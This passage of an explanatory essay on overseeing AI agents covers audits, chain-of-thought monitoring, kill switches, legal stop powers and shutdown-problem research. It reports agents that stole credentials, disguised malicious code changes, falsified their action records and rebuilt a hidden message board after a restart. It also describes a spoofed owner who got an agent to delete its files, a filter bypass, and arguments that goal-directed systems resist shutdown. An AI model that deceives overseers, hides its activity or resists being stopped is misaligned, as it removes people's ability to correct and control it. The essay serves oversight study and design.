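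Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided. Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under an innocent description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that Sol lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. People can understand a record of this size only with the help of another AI system, and they then have to decide how far to trust that system.

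OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it, and they praise its openness. They also admit that they made some editing decisions partly to keep companies willing to invite investigators. According to The Decoder, METR had argued in July that AI companies should systematically log such incidents and that independent researchers should ideally investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. In this case, OpenAI still decided which questions the outside investigators could ask.

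### Written reasoning as evidence

The investigators learned about motives mostly from the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. A chain of thought is a record of what the model wrote, but it is weaker evidence of why the model acted, because the written steps may omit whatever determined the action.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what caused its answer. They slipped hints about the answer into exam questions and, where a hint had changed a model's answer, checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%, so a reader of those transcripts would usually have missed the real cause of the answer. Both models are old by now, and the percentages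 may not carry over to current ones.

The reasoning from the Hugging Face incident was much more candid. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Agents that worked hard to falsify their recorded actions did not seem to try to disguise their thoughts, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why. One of their guesses is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the models may not have learned to hide anything there. If so, the candour depends on how a developer trains its models and could disappear without any visible change in the product.

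Monitorability, meaning how well a reader can detect what a model is doing from its reasoning, may already be declining. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that it had fallen for GPT-6 Astra.

A firm should therefore keep the agent's reasoning, but give much more weight to a concern the agent records than to the absence of one. If the invoice agent writes that a supplier's new bank details look suspicious and then pays, the firm has learned something important. If the agent records no such concern, the firm still needs the invoice, the gate's log and the bank's confirmation to find out whether the payment was right.

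### How much a sample can find

Nobody will review all 400 payments every day, so the firm has to choose some. Suppose ten of the day's payments are bad and the clerk checks 20 at random. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, the chance that she picks at least one bad payment is:

1 − C(390, 20) / C(400, 20) ≈ 0.40

If the same thing happens on five days, the chance that she finds at least one is 1 − 0.595⁵, or about 93%. So even with a modest sample, she will probably discover within a week that something is wrong.

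The checks will miss most of the bad payments. Over those five days the clerk checks 100 of 2,000 payments and finds, on average, 2.5 of the 50 bad ones. The calculation also assumes that she recognises every bad payment she checks. If she recognises only four in five, her chance of finding at least one falls to about 34% for a day and 87% for the week.

Rare errors are even harder to catch. If there is one bad payment a day, each day's sample has a 5% chance of including it, and the clerk needs 14 days to have a better than even chance of finding one. If each bad payment is for €5,000, the firm may have lost €70,000 by then.

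The firm can find more bad payments by adding checks where it expects them. Suppose all ten bad payments follow a change of bank details, and only 15 payments a day follow such a change. By checking those 15, the clerk would examine every bad payment with less work than the random sample takes. She still needs the random sample, because a targeted check finds only the kinds of error somebody has already thought of. The agent and the suppliers should also be unable to predict which payments she will pick.

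### When the action cannot be undone

A review can correct a past action only if someone can still reverse it. After the July attack, Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials and OpenAI could rebuild the systems its agents had broken into, but neither could undo the agents' copying of private data. Similarly, if the clerk discovers on Friday that Monday's payment went to a fraudster, the bank may find the fraudster's account empty. The record can still help the firm fix the weakness before the next fraud, and it may help settle who bears the loss.

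The firm can review some actions before they take effect. If the gate holds the day's payments until five o'clock, the clerk can check the same 20 payments at four. She has the same 40% chance of finding a bad one, but if she does, she can hold back the whole batch while somebody looks into it. This delays payments by a few hours, which hardly matters for most invoices.

Other actions, such as blocking a stolen payment card, must be taken quickly to be useful. When such an action is also irreversible, the firm depends on limits it has set in advance and on being able to halt the agent before it acts again.

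## Reliable interruption: stopping a system that is running

The fourth of the seven criteria is that people can halt an agent, including any actions it has queued or delegated, in time to prevent harm. The interruption has to take effect while the system is still acting, which distinguishes it from a company withdrawing a product after an accident or a laboratory pausing training.

### Asking an agent to stop

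A researcher at Meta gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she approved. According to Huang, the agent's memory system dropped this instruction and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent kept going until she ended the process manually.

Her commands were presumably just more text for the model to weigh against its task. Ending the process worked because the operating system does that without any input from the model. Perez points out that conventional software carries out a model's requests, so people can stop that software by conventional means, such as cancelling a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces.

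This is a single secondhand case, so it can't show how often agents ignore such messages. But even an agent with no reason to resist being stopped can miss or misread a message, so a firm should not rely on a chat box to stop one. Whether a capable system might have such a reason is a separate question.

### What has to stop

Ending the process was enough to stop the email agent because it did all its work in one place. The invoice agent has helpers and a queue, so the firm has to stop four things.

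| What has to stop | How the firm stops it | What happens if the firm forgets |
|---|---|---|
| The process | Ends the program that runs the agent | The agent reads the next invoice |
| Its credentials | Cancels its login to the payment gate | A restarted copy can pay at once |
| Its delegates | Ends each helper and cancels its login | Ten helpers go on paying without the agent |
| Queued actions | Holds or cancels payments at the gate and the bank | The bank sends 60 payments overnight |

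It is also safer to close the gate first, because no new payment can then go out while the clerk deals with the rest. Many servers automatically restart a program that has ended, so if she only ends the process, the agent may be running again a few seconds later with a working login.

Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath, and the power supply. Different companies usually control these places, and a halt at any one of them is partial. If the developer stops the model, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the firm cuts off one tool, the program may retry or use another. Cutting the power can destroy logs people will need afterwards. Halting the agent at any of these places also doesn't recall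 a payment that has already arrived.

Stopping a system in one place may not stop it elsewhere. When Hugging Face was attacked in July, it cut off the intruders, but OpenAI's agents went on compromising OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, published advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice is interim and that formal guidance will replace it. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that organisations should keep an emergency shutdown that lets them rapidly "pull the plug". According to an opinion piece in Gulf News, the NCSC says that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models, as well as stopping the agents' processes.

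The NCSC also wants each agent to have its own identity and limited, short-lived credentials, SC Magazine UK reports. With separate identities, the firm can cut off one agent without disabling the others. Short-lived credentials limit how long the forgotten helper can keep its access. If its login expires every hour unless the gate renews it, the helper loses access within an hour of the last renewal.

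### Safe states

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold the train on their own, so it also depended on its air brakes. That night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed, which left no locomotive running to supply the air brakes. As Perez recounts, the pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where it derailed and burned, killing 47 people.

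The train had already stopped when these events began, but it lacked a safe state, a condition in which a system can be left halted without the halt causing harm.

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into categories. A category 0 stop removes power immediately, while a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest in a controlled way and then removes power. Neither is always safer. A saw that has caught someone's sleeve should lose power at once, but a chemical plant may need to cool and release pressure in a set order because an abrupt halt can cause an explosion.

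Software has the same problem in a milder form. Suppose the clerk kills the invoice agent just after it has sent a payment but before it has recorded it. When the agent restarts, it finds the invoice still marked unpaid and pays it again. A controlled stop would let the agent finish or cancel the current payment and record the result before losing access. But if a fraudster's email has misled the agent, a controlled stop gives it time to make another bad payment and relies on it to shut itself down properly.

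The firm can avoid this choice by having the gate handle the orderly part of the shutdown. The gate immediately rejects all new requests from the agent, as in a category 0 stop, and then settles the payments it already holds, as in category 1. The agent reaches a safe state when no new payment can leave, the firm knows whether each payment in progress has gone out, the logs are intact, and somebody can pay urgent bills by hand.

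The definition of a safe state depends on the task, and a few services cannot be halted safely. If an agent halts halfway through moving customer records between two databases, both databases may be incomplete, so the safe state might be the last point at which one of them was complete.

### What a delay costs

A stop takes time, and a fast agent can do a lot of damage before it takes effect. For an agent that repeats the same harmful action, a simple estimate is:

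loss = action rate × (detection time + decision time + propagation time) × loss per action

Detection time lasts until a person or monitoring software notices the problem. Decision time lasts from then until someone with the power to stop the agent gives the order. Propagation time is how long the order takes to reach everything that has to stop.

OpenAI has a rule for its own most severe monitoring alerts, according to Gulf News. Staff should pause the activity concerned unless they establish, within 30 minutes of being paged, that the alert is false. This is a sensible default, since uncertainty leads to a pause. Suppose the firm adopts the same rule for its invoice agent. A fault then makes the agent pay forged invoices of €5,000 at five a minute, six times its usual pace. Monitoring software notices after one minute, the staff use their full 30 minutes, and the stop takes one more minute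 to reach the gate. The loss is:

5 × (1 + 30 + 1) × €5,000 = €800,000

Almost all of the loss comes from the 30 minutes spent deciding. If the firm paused the system first and investigated afterwards, the delay would be two minutes and the loss €50,000. Faster software would barely help, because detection and propagation take only two of the 32 minutes.

A daily ceiling of €50,000 produces the same result without anyone responding. The gate pays ten forged invoices in two minutes and blocks the eleventh. The ceiling also gives the staff time to think, since waiting another half-hour costs the firm nothing more that day.

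Even a quick human response is slow compared with how fast an agent can act. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes how AISI noticed unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity evaluation on 28 July 2026, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. In an hour, the faulty invoice agent would make 300 payments totalling €1.5 million if no ceiling stopped it.

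The formula leaves out anything that continues after the stop. If 60 payments of €5,000 are still in a queue that the stop order does not reach, the firm has to add €300,000 to the result. The Eurasia Review article warns that an average response time should never hide occasional delays that exceed a critical deadline. For example, a firm that responds in two minutes on weekdays may take ten hours on a Saturday night.

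The formula doesn't help when a single action does all the damage, such as deleting a database, because stopping the agent afterward is too late. The firm then has to hold the action before it takes effect, as the gate can with a day's payments. Perez suggests that the law could require such a delay for some irreversible actions. For instance, a database could keep deleted records recoverable for a week.

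### Four questions about any stop

Deciding to stop a system takes a long time partly because organisations have not settled who decides. Perez, a legal scholar, argues that stopping it depends on institutions as much as on a switch. He compares four cases by asking what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts.

| Case | What can people stop? | Who may stop it? | On what evidence? | Whose knowledge counts? |
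|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The steps, at once and usually safely | Anyone present | A hazard in plain view | Anybody's |
| Process plant | The process, in a set order | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | Thresholds fixed in advance | Certified experts and officials |
| Railway | A train, in coordination with the others | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers check and act | Signals defined in rule books | Passengers and staff |
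| AI agent | Parts of it, at several sites | Developer, deployer and infrastructure firms, each for its own part | Mostly the firm's own judgment | Developer, deployer and user each know a part |

People can fail to use even a simple stop button. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes. Two accidents prove little, but they suggest that people need to know about a stop button before an emergency.

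In a process plant, operators may have to interpret the evidence that something is wrong. Several alarms sounded at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, but the control room attributed the high pressure to a familiar, harmless fault. A leak killed four workers. The person who knows that a unit should be stopped may also lack the authority to stop it. In response to a 2012 refinery fire, California gave any refinery employee the right to recommend a shutdown, and the operator in charge of a unit the right to order one.

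A stop signal needs a response. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked as designed, but the passengers saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. Nineteenth-century railways had a good rule for missing signals. A driver who ran over a detonator, a small warning charge on the rail, had to stop, and if no further signal came, he had to treat that as a danger signal.

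The clerk is the person most likely to notice the invoice agent doing something odd, such as making three payments to the same supplier in a minute. If she needs the finance manager's permission to stop it, she may have to wait until he is back from lunch. In earlier guidance, the NCSC told organisations to work out before deployment who can stop an agent if something goes wrong, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. A reasonable rule for this firm is that anyone in the accounts office may pause the agent but only the manager may restart it, because a premature restart could do much more harm than an unnecessary pause.

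### What stopped harmful systems in practice

Perez also studied what has stopped AI systems that caused harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, as it stood in May 2026. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He then excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. Where the models disagreed, he decided some cases himself and settled the rest by rules he had registered before applying them to the full set.

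Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or 80%. The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by a private organisation, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from an agency or other executive body | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off within the system as it ran | 32 |

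The mechanism that most resembles a kill switch was the rarest. Perez also asked whether a stop would have been feasible in the 972 incidents without one. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority for one and 126 lacked the technology. He found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle.

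This seems to suggest that lawmakers limit the ability to stop AI more than engineers do. For agents, the opposite is true. Of the 35 agentic systems that could have had a stop but lacked one, 30 were missing a technical element. But most of those 30 were vehicles or robots, and only six were software agents, too few to say much about an agent that pays invoices.

The figure of 506 also depends a good deal on a coding rule. Perez told the models to count harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps. His reasoning was that the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. Claude cited this rule in its reasons for 331 of the 506 cases. To test the rule's effect, Perez reversed only the 78 cases in which it had settled a disagreement between the models, and the legal share fell from 80% to between 68% and 77%. Rejecting the rule altogether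 might lower the share much further.

The models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents (Cohen's kappa 0.47), on what had stopped the system in 80% (0.46), and on whether a stop was feasible in 60% (0.32). Kappa corrects for agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1. The division of the 972 incidents into 340 and 632 depends on the judgment of feasibility, where agreement was weakest. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. There is no agreement figure for the choice between legal and technical gaps.

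The database is also subject to reporting bias, because it collects things that went wrong and a stop that prevents harm is less likely to make the news. The 80% is therefore not the rate at which attempts to stop AI fail. The bias probably affects technical cut-offs most, because a good one acts before there is anything to report, so the 32 may understate how often they work. The coding was also strict. When a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall, the mall docked its robots within days, but this counted as no stop because the harm was already complete.

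The study supports a more modest claim. If a harmful system runs long enough for the public to hear about it and is then stopped, it is usually stopped by a company, an agency or a court.

### What the law requires

The best-known legal provision on stopping is in the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and halt it in a safe state. This requirement, like the Act's logging duties, will not apply before December 2027. Deployers must also suspend their use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

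As Perez points out, the Act does not define a safe state. It also does not specify who may order the halt, on what evidence, or when the system may start again. No public authority has the power to use the stop button.

Seven of the forty AI laws, standards and company policies he surveyed contain a binding requirement about stopping a system, and only three of those, from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system in operation. The Korean law lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The Vietnamese law requires developers and providers to respond to a serious incident with technical measures that include suspending or recalling the system, and it lets state agencies demand the same measures.

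American law has no equivalent. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He has since asked experts, through an executive order, for recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and on independent checks that the shutoffs work. Gulf News notes that the order doesn't establish that a reliable, universal shutoff exists. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 but not enacted, would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to act after certain incidents.

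Hardly any of this would help the firm with the invoice agent, which probably does not count as high-risk in Europe. Perez found no law that obliges the companies behind a single deployment to cooperate in stopping it. The firm would have to arrange this cooperation by contract, for example by getting the bank to promise to hold outgoing payments within five minutes of a call.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

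In June 2026 the US government stopped an AI service using a law meant for something else. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use. Fable 5 added filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

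The government pointed to a demonstrated method of bypassing the filters, but published no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. After Anthropic trained a new filter against the method, access returned in stages, ending with Fable 5 becoming available worldwide again on 1 July.

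Perez uses the episode to show that being able to stop a system technically does not answer his other three questions. Anthropic could cut off access, but the two sides disagreed about who should have the power to order a stop, what evidence should justify one, and who should have the final say on the model's safety.

The technical means also could not cut off only the people named in the order, so American users lost the service even though the order did not cover them. The invoice agent needs finer controls for the same reason, so that if one supplier's account is suspect, the firm can freeze payments to that supplier and let the others through.

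The suspension also depended on Anthropic running the models itself. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can shut down its own service, but this has no effect on copies that other people run.

### When stopping is the mistake

People can also stop a system they should have left running. An emergency stop on an escalator can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority did not publicise the stop buttons on its escalators, for fear of pranksters, until a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

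A government can do more damage with a stop order than a prankster can. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued a second order with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

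AI agents can also obey stop commands from people who have no authority to give them. In a case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner, and the agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and give him its administrative privileges. So a system that obeys stop commands from anyone is unsafe too, and Perez concludes that something independent of the agent has to check who is giving the order.

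Such checks take time, so they are hard to combine with a button that anybody can press. The firm can reduce this conflict by limiting what its stop command does. A pause that only closes the gate is easy to reverse, so it needs little proof of identity. The command should never delete files or transfer privileges.

Whether to pause on a doubtful alert then depends on a comparison:

probability that the alert is true × loss that the pause prevents > cost of the pause

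Without a ceiling, pausing the invoice agent immediately instead of after 30 minutes prevents a loss of €750,000 if the alert is real. If a pause costs €500 in staff time and late fees, it is worth making even when only one alert in 1,000 is real. With the ceiling, an immediate pause saves nothing more that day, so the firm can investigate the alert first. The figures would be very different for an agent that dispatches ambulances, where a mistaken pause could lead to deaths.

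### Stand-down drills

An organisation can find out whether its stop mechanism works by using it before an emergency. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill", which checks that an agent ordered to stand down has lost all system access and stopped all activity. Organisations should run the drill on agents working as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they accomplish together. The article says organisations should give agents no system access until they pass the drill.

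To test the invoice agent, the firm could queue 20 small payments to its own test account, have the agent start three helpers, and order a stop without warning the accounts office. It would then measure the time from the stop order to the last payment leaving. The timing should come from the bank's records, because the agent's screen may be wrong. An article in Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical military supply system whose main interface acknowledges a stop while a delegated agent goes on changing shipments through a separate service. The firm should also repeat the test under bad conditions, for example when the clerk is off sick or one helper runs on another company's server, and plan around the slowest result.

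A drill should include the restart. When US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, they made each aircraft's return depend on specific corrections rather than a set date. OpenAI's restart in July 2026 went less well because the people in charge did not know about the agents' message board, and the agents had a new one within a day. Before the invoice agent restarts, somebody should check every payment that was in progress when it stopped, and be able to explain what went wrong and what has changed.

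The accounts office also needs practice at paying suppliers without the agent. If nobody remembers how, staff will hesitate to press the button, which adds to the decision time.

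## Whether a goal-directed system would accept being stopped

A stop button is easy to rely on when the system cannot interfere with it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that almost certainly doesn't know people can switch it off and could not prevent them. Whether MuZero stops depends only on what people want. But if a system knew about its off switch, could disable it, and had a goal it could pursue better by staying on, the outcome would also depend on that goal. (In this literature, a system "wants" or "prefers" something if it acts as though it did.)

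### Why most goals seem to favour staying on

The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up the problem with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot sent for coffee needs no survival instinct to avoid its off switch, because it will fail at its errand if somebody switches it off. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom generalised this into an argument with three steps:

1. For a wide range of goals and situations, a system is more likely to achieve its goal if it keeps running.
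2. Systems with such goals are therefore likely to try to keep running.
3. They are therefore likely to avoid shutdown.

The opening premise usually holds for a system with a single goal. If the invoice agent's only goal is to clear the day's invoices, every minute it is switched off leaves some unpaid. The premise can fail, for example, when the system has already achieved its goal.

The move to step 2 is weaker. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a system may have several goals, one of which may be to respect what people want. Staying on could then serve one goal and damage another, so we can't predict what the system will do without knowing its goals and how much weight each has. Step 3 also needs a premise that the argument leaves out, because a system with a reason to avoid shutdown may not know about the switch, may be unable to reach it, or may find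 that tampering does its goals more harm than good.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to show that training is likely to produce systems that avoid shutdown. They assumed that a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, and described new situations in which most of those functions reward staying on. Thorstad objects that this assumption makes training useless for predicting behaviour in new situations. Yet someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, and current models also apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases, though imperfectly. This is a good objection to counting reward functions, but a model could also learn to finish its tasks and carry that over to new situations, where it would have a reason to avoid shutdown.

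Thorstad mainly criticizes the use of the argument to predict human extinction. He notes that an existential catastrophe would ruin many of the goals a system might have, which gives even a fairly selfish system a reason to stop. This should do little to reassure a firm, because an agent that pays forged invoices may lose nothing it cares about when the firm loses the money.

In experiments, some language models have interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task, but researchers disagree about whether this shows a tendency towards self-preservation or results only from unclear instructions.

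### How interruptions can bias learning

A system can also learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about its off switch. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn higher numerical rewards. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. These interruptions reduce the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, less than the reward for sorting them, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner still wants the boxes from outside.

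Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. They call a system safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have done so before. Such a system does not learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

Some learning algorithms already have this property. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard ones, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move this estimate towards a target:

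Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × (Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the system actually takes next)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If a person forces the robot to do something else, Q-learning still uses the best action the robot could have taken, so the override does not lower its estimate. Sarsa uses the forced action, so it underestimates the value of situations where people often intervene. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by having Sarsa use an action the robot would have chosen itself.

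Their proofs for these algorithms assume a limited number of situations, all of which the system can revisit indefinitely. The override must also fail some of the time early in training so that the system can explore, which is undesirable in an emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly and include the usual reinforcement learning methods for language models. The proofs also don't cover what a language model may learn about off switches from the text it reads.

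A system that never expects an interruption won't prepare for one. Orseau and Armstrong mention a system that people switch off at two o'clock every night. It should put its work in order beforehand, and they suggest that getting it to do so may require a completely different solution.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a reason for a system to keep its off switch working. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

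Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The person knows which it is, but the robot does not. Switching off is worth 0. The other two choices are worth:

acting at once: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

deferring to a person who never errs: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The robot does better by deferring to the person, because they allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad. If someone pressed the switch at random, deferring would bring no such benefit.

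People do make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong choice at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth:

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 0.18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

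The limit also depends on the probability p that the robot assigns to harm. When p is below one third, the robot does better by deferring only if e is less than 2p / (1 + p).

| Robot's estimate of the chance of harm | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Deferring pays if the person's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
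| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

As the robot becomes more confident, it tolerates fewer human errors. In their general model, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain has no reason to defer to anyone who ever errs.

If the robot's confidence is justified, acting at once may be the right choice, since a fallible person would block more good actions than bad ones. But the robot relies on its own estimate, which may be wrong. Suppose it puts the chance of harm at 1% when the true figure is 10%, and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot acts at once, which is worth 7 on average, although deferring would have been worth 8.45. An overconfident system can therefore bypass the person when her judgment would help.

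Designers can't solve this by making the system as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the system less useful, and that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the system has to choose from.

The game also simplifies by having a single round and making the person's decision the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers cases where the person and the system each know things the other does not. In these cases, giving either of them more information can make the system defer more or less.

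Training could also weaken a system's deference to people. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, without letting them say that they can't rank the two. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that someone who has to choose may choose differently each time. She then looks irrational to the system, which gives it less reason to defer to her.

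The most important assumption is that the system is trying to do what is best for the person, and a developer who could guarantee this would already have solved much of the problem.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asks what happens without that guarantee. He considers an agent that will shut down if somebody presses a button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. He proves three theorems, which in rough terms say:

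- **First Theorem:** an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause the pressing.
- **Second Theorem:** an agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- **Third Theorem:** an agent patient enough to be useful will accept costs now to influence whether somebody presses the button later, and a more patient agent will accept higher costs.

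These results are troubling because developers want agents to be discriminating and patient. The First Theorem rests on six assumptions about the agent, which Thorstad lists:

1. Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
2. If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. It prefers a higher chance of getting what it prefers.
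4. It does not mind if probability shifts between outcomes to which it is indifferent.
5. It plans by predicting its later choices and working backwards from them.
6. It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

To be sure that an agent will not interfere with the shutdown button, a designer must be sure it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley briefly examined the conditions and found none that a useful agent could clearly violate in a way that would clearly help.

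Thorstad disputes the last assumption on the list. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but its preference changes when it is told to drop it, and it does. A request to shut down could likewise change an agent's preferences. The request is evidence that carrying on would do harm, as in the off-switch game. It also makes tampering an act of disobedience, which an agent that respects people's wishes would want to avoid.

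Both replies depend on the agent already caring somewhat about what people want. Thornley thinks it would be hard to train an agent that always does what we want, or one with a specific aversion to tampering. Thorstad responds that an agent can heed an urgent warning without being perfectly obedient. They disagree about how much respect for human wishes training will produce, and the theorems cannot settle that.

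### Making the agent neutral about when it stops

An early proposal was to make the agent indifferent to being switched off by compensating it for the reward it would lose. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this at best produced an agent that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Indifference is also fragile, because an agent that is exactly indifferent between stopping and continuing will prefer to continue if doing so brings even a small gain, such as one more paid invoice.

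Thornley's later work uses incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked. An extra €100 in a lawyer's salary probably won't sway someone who can't decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because the extra money would decide the choice for someone who was indifferent. He proposes that an agent should have preferences only between histories of the same length. The invoice agent would prefer paying 50 invoices by noon to paying 40 by noon, but it would have no preference between stopping at noon and stopping at five. It would then have no reason to put effort into delaying a stop.

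Thorstad describes experiments in which Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave like this in simple grid worlds, where the agents moved between squares collecting coins. The agents learned to choose almost evenly between shorter and longer runs, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

Thorstad objects that a longer run is often more useful. In one of his examples, an agent has two moves but can get three more by pressing a button that delays its shutdown. The trained agent chooses between the short and long runs at random, however many coins the extra moves would bring, so there is no limit to how many coins it might give up. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. This loss may be small for the invoice agent, since the firm decides its working hours. But the example also reveals a gap in the protection, because an agent with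 no reason to prefer either run delays its own shutdown about half the time.

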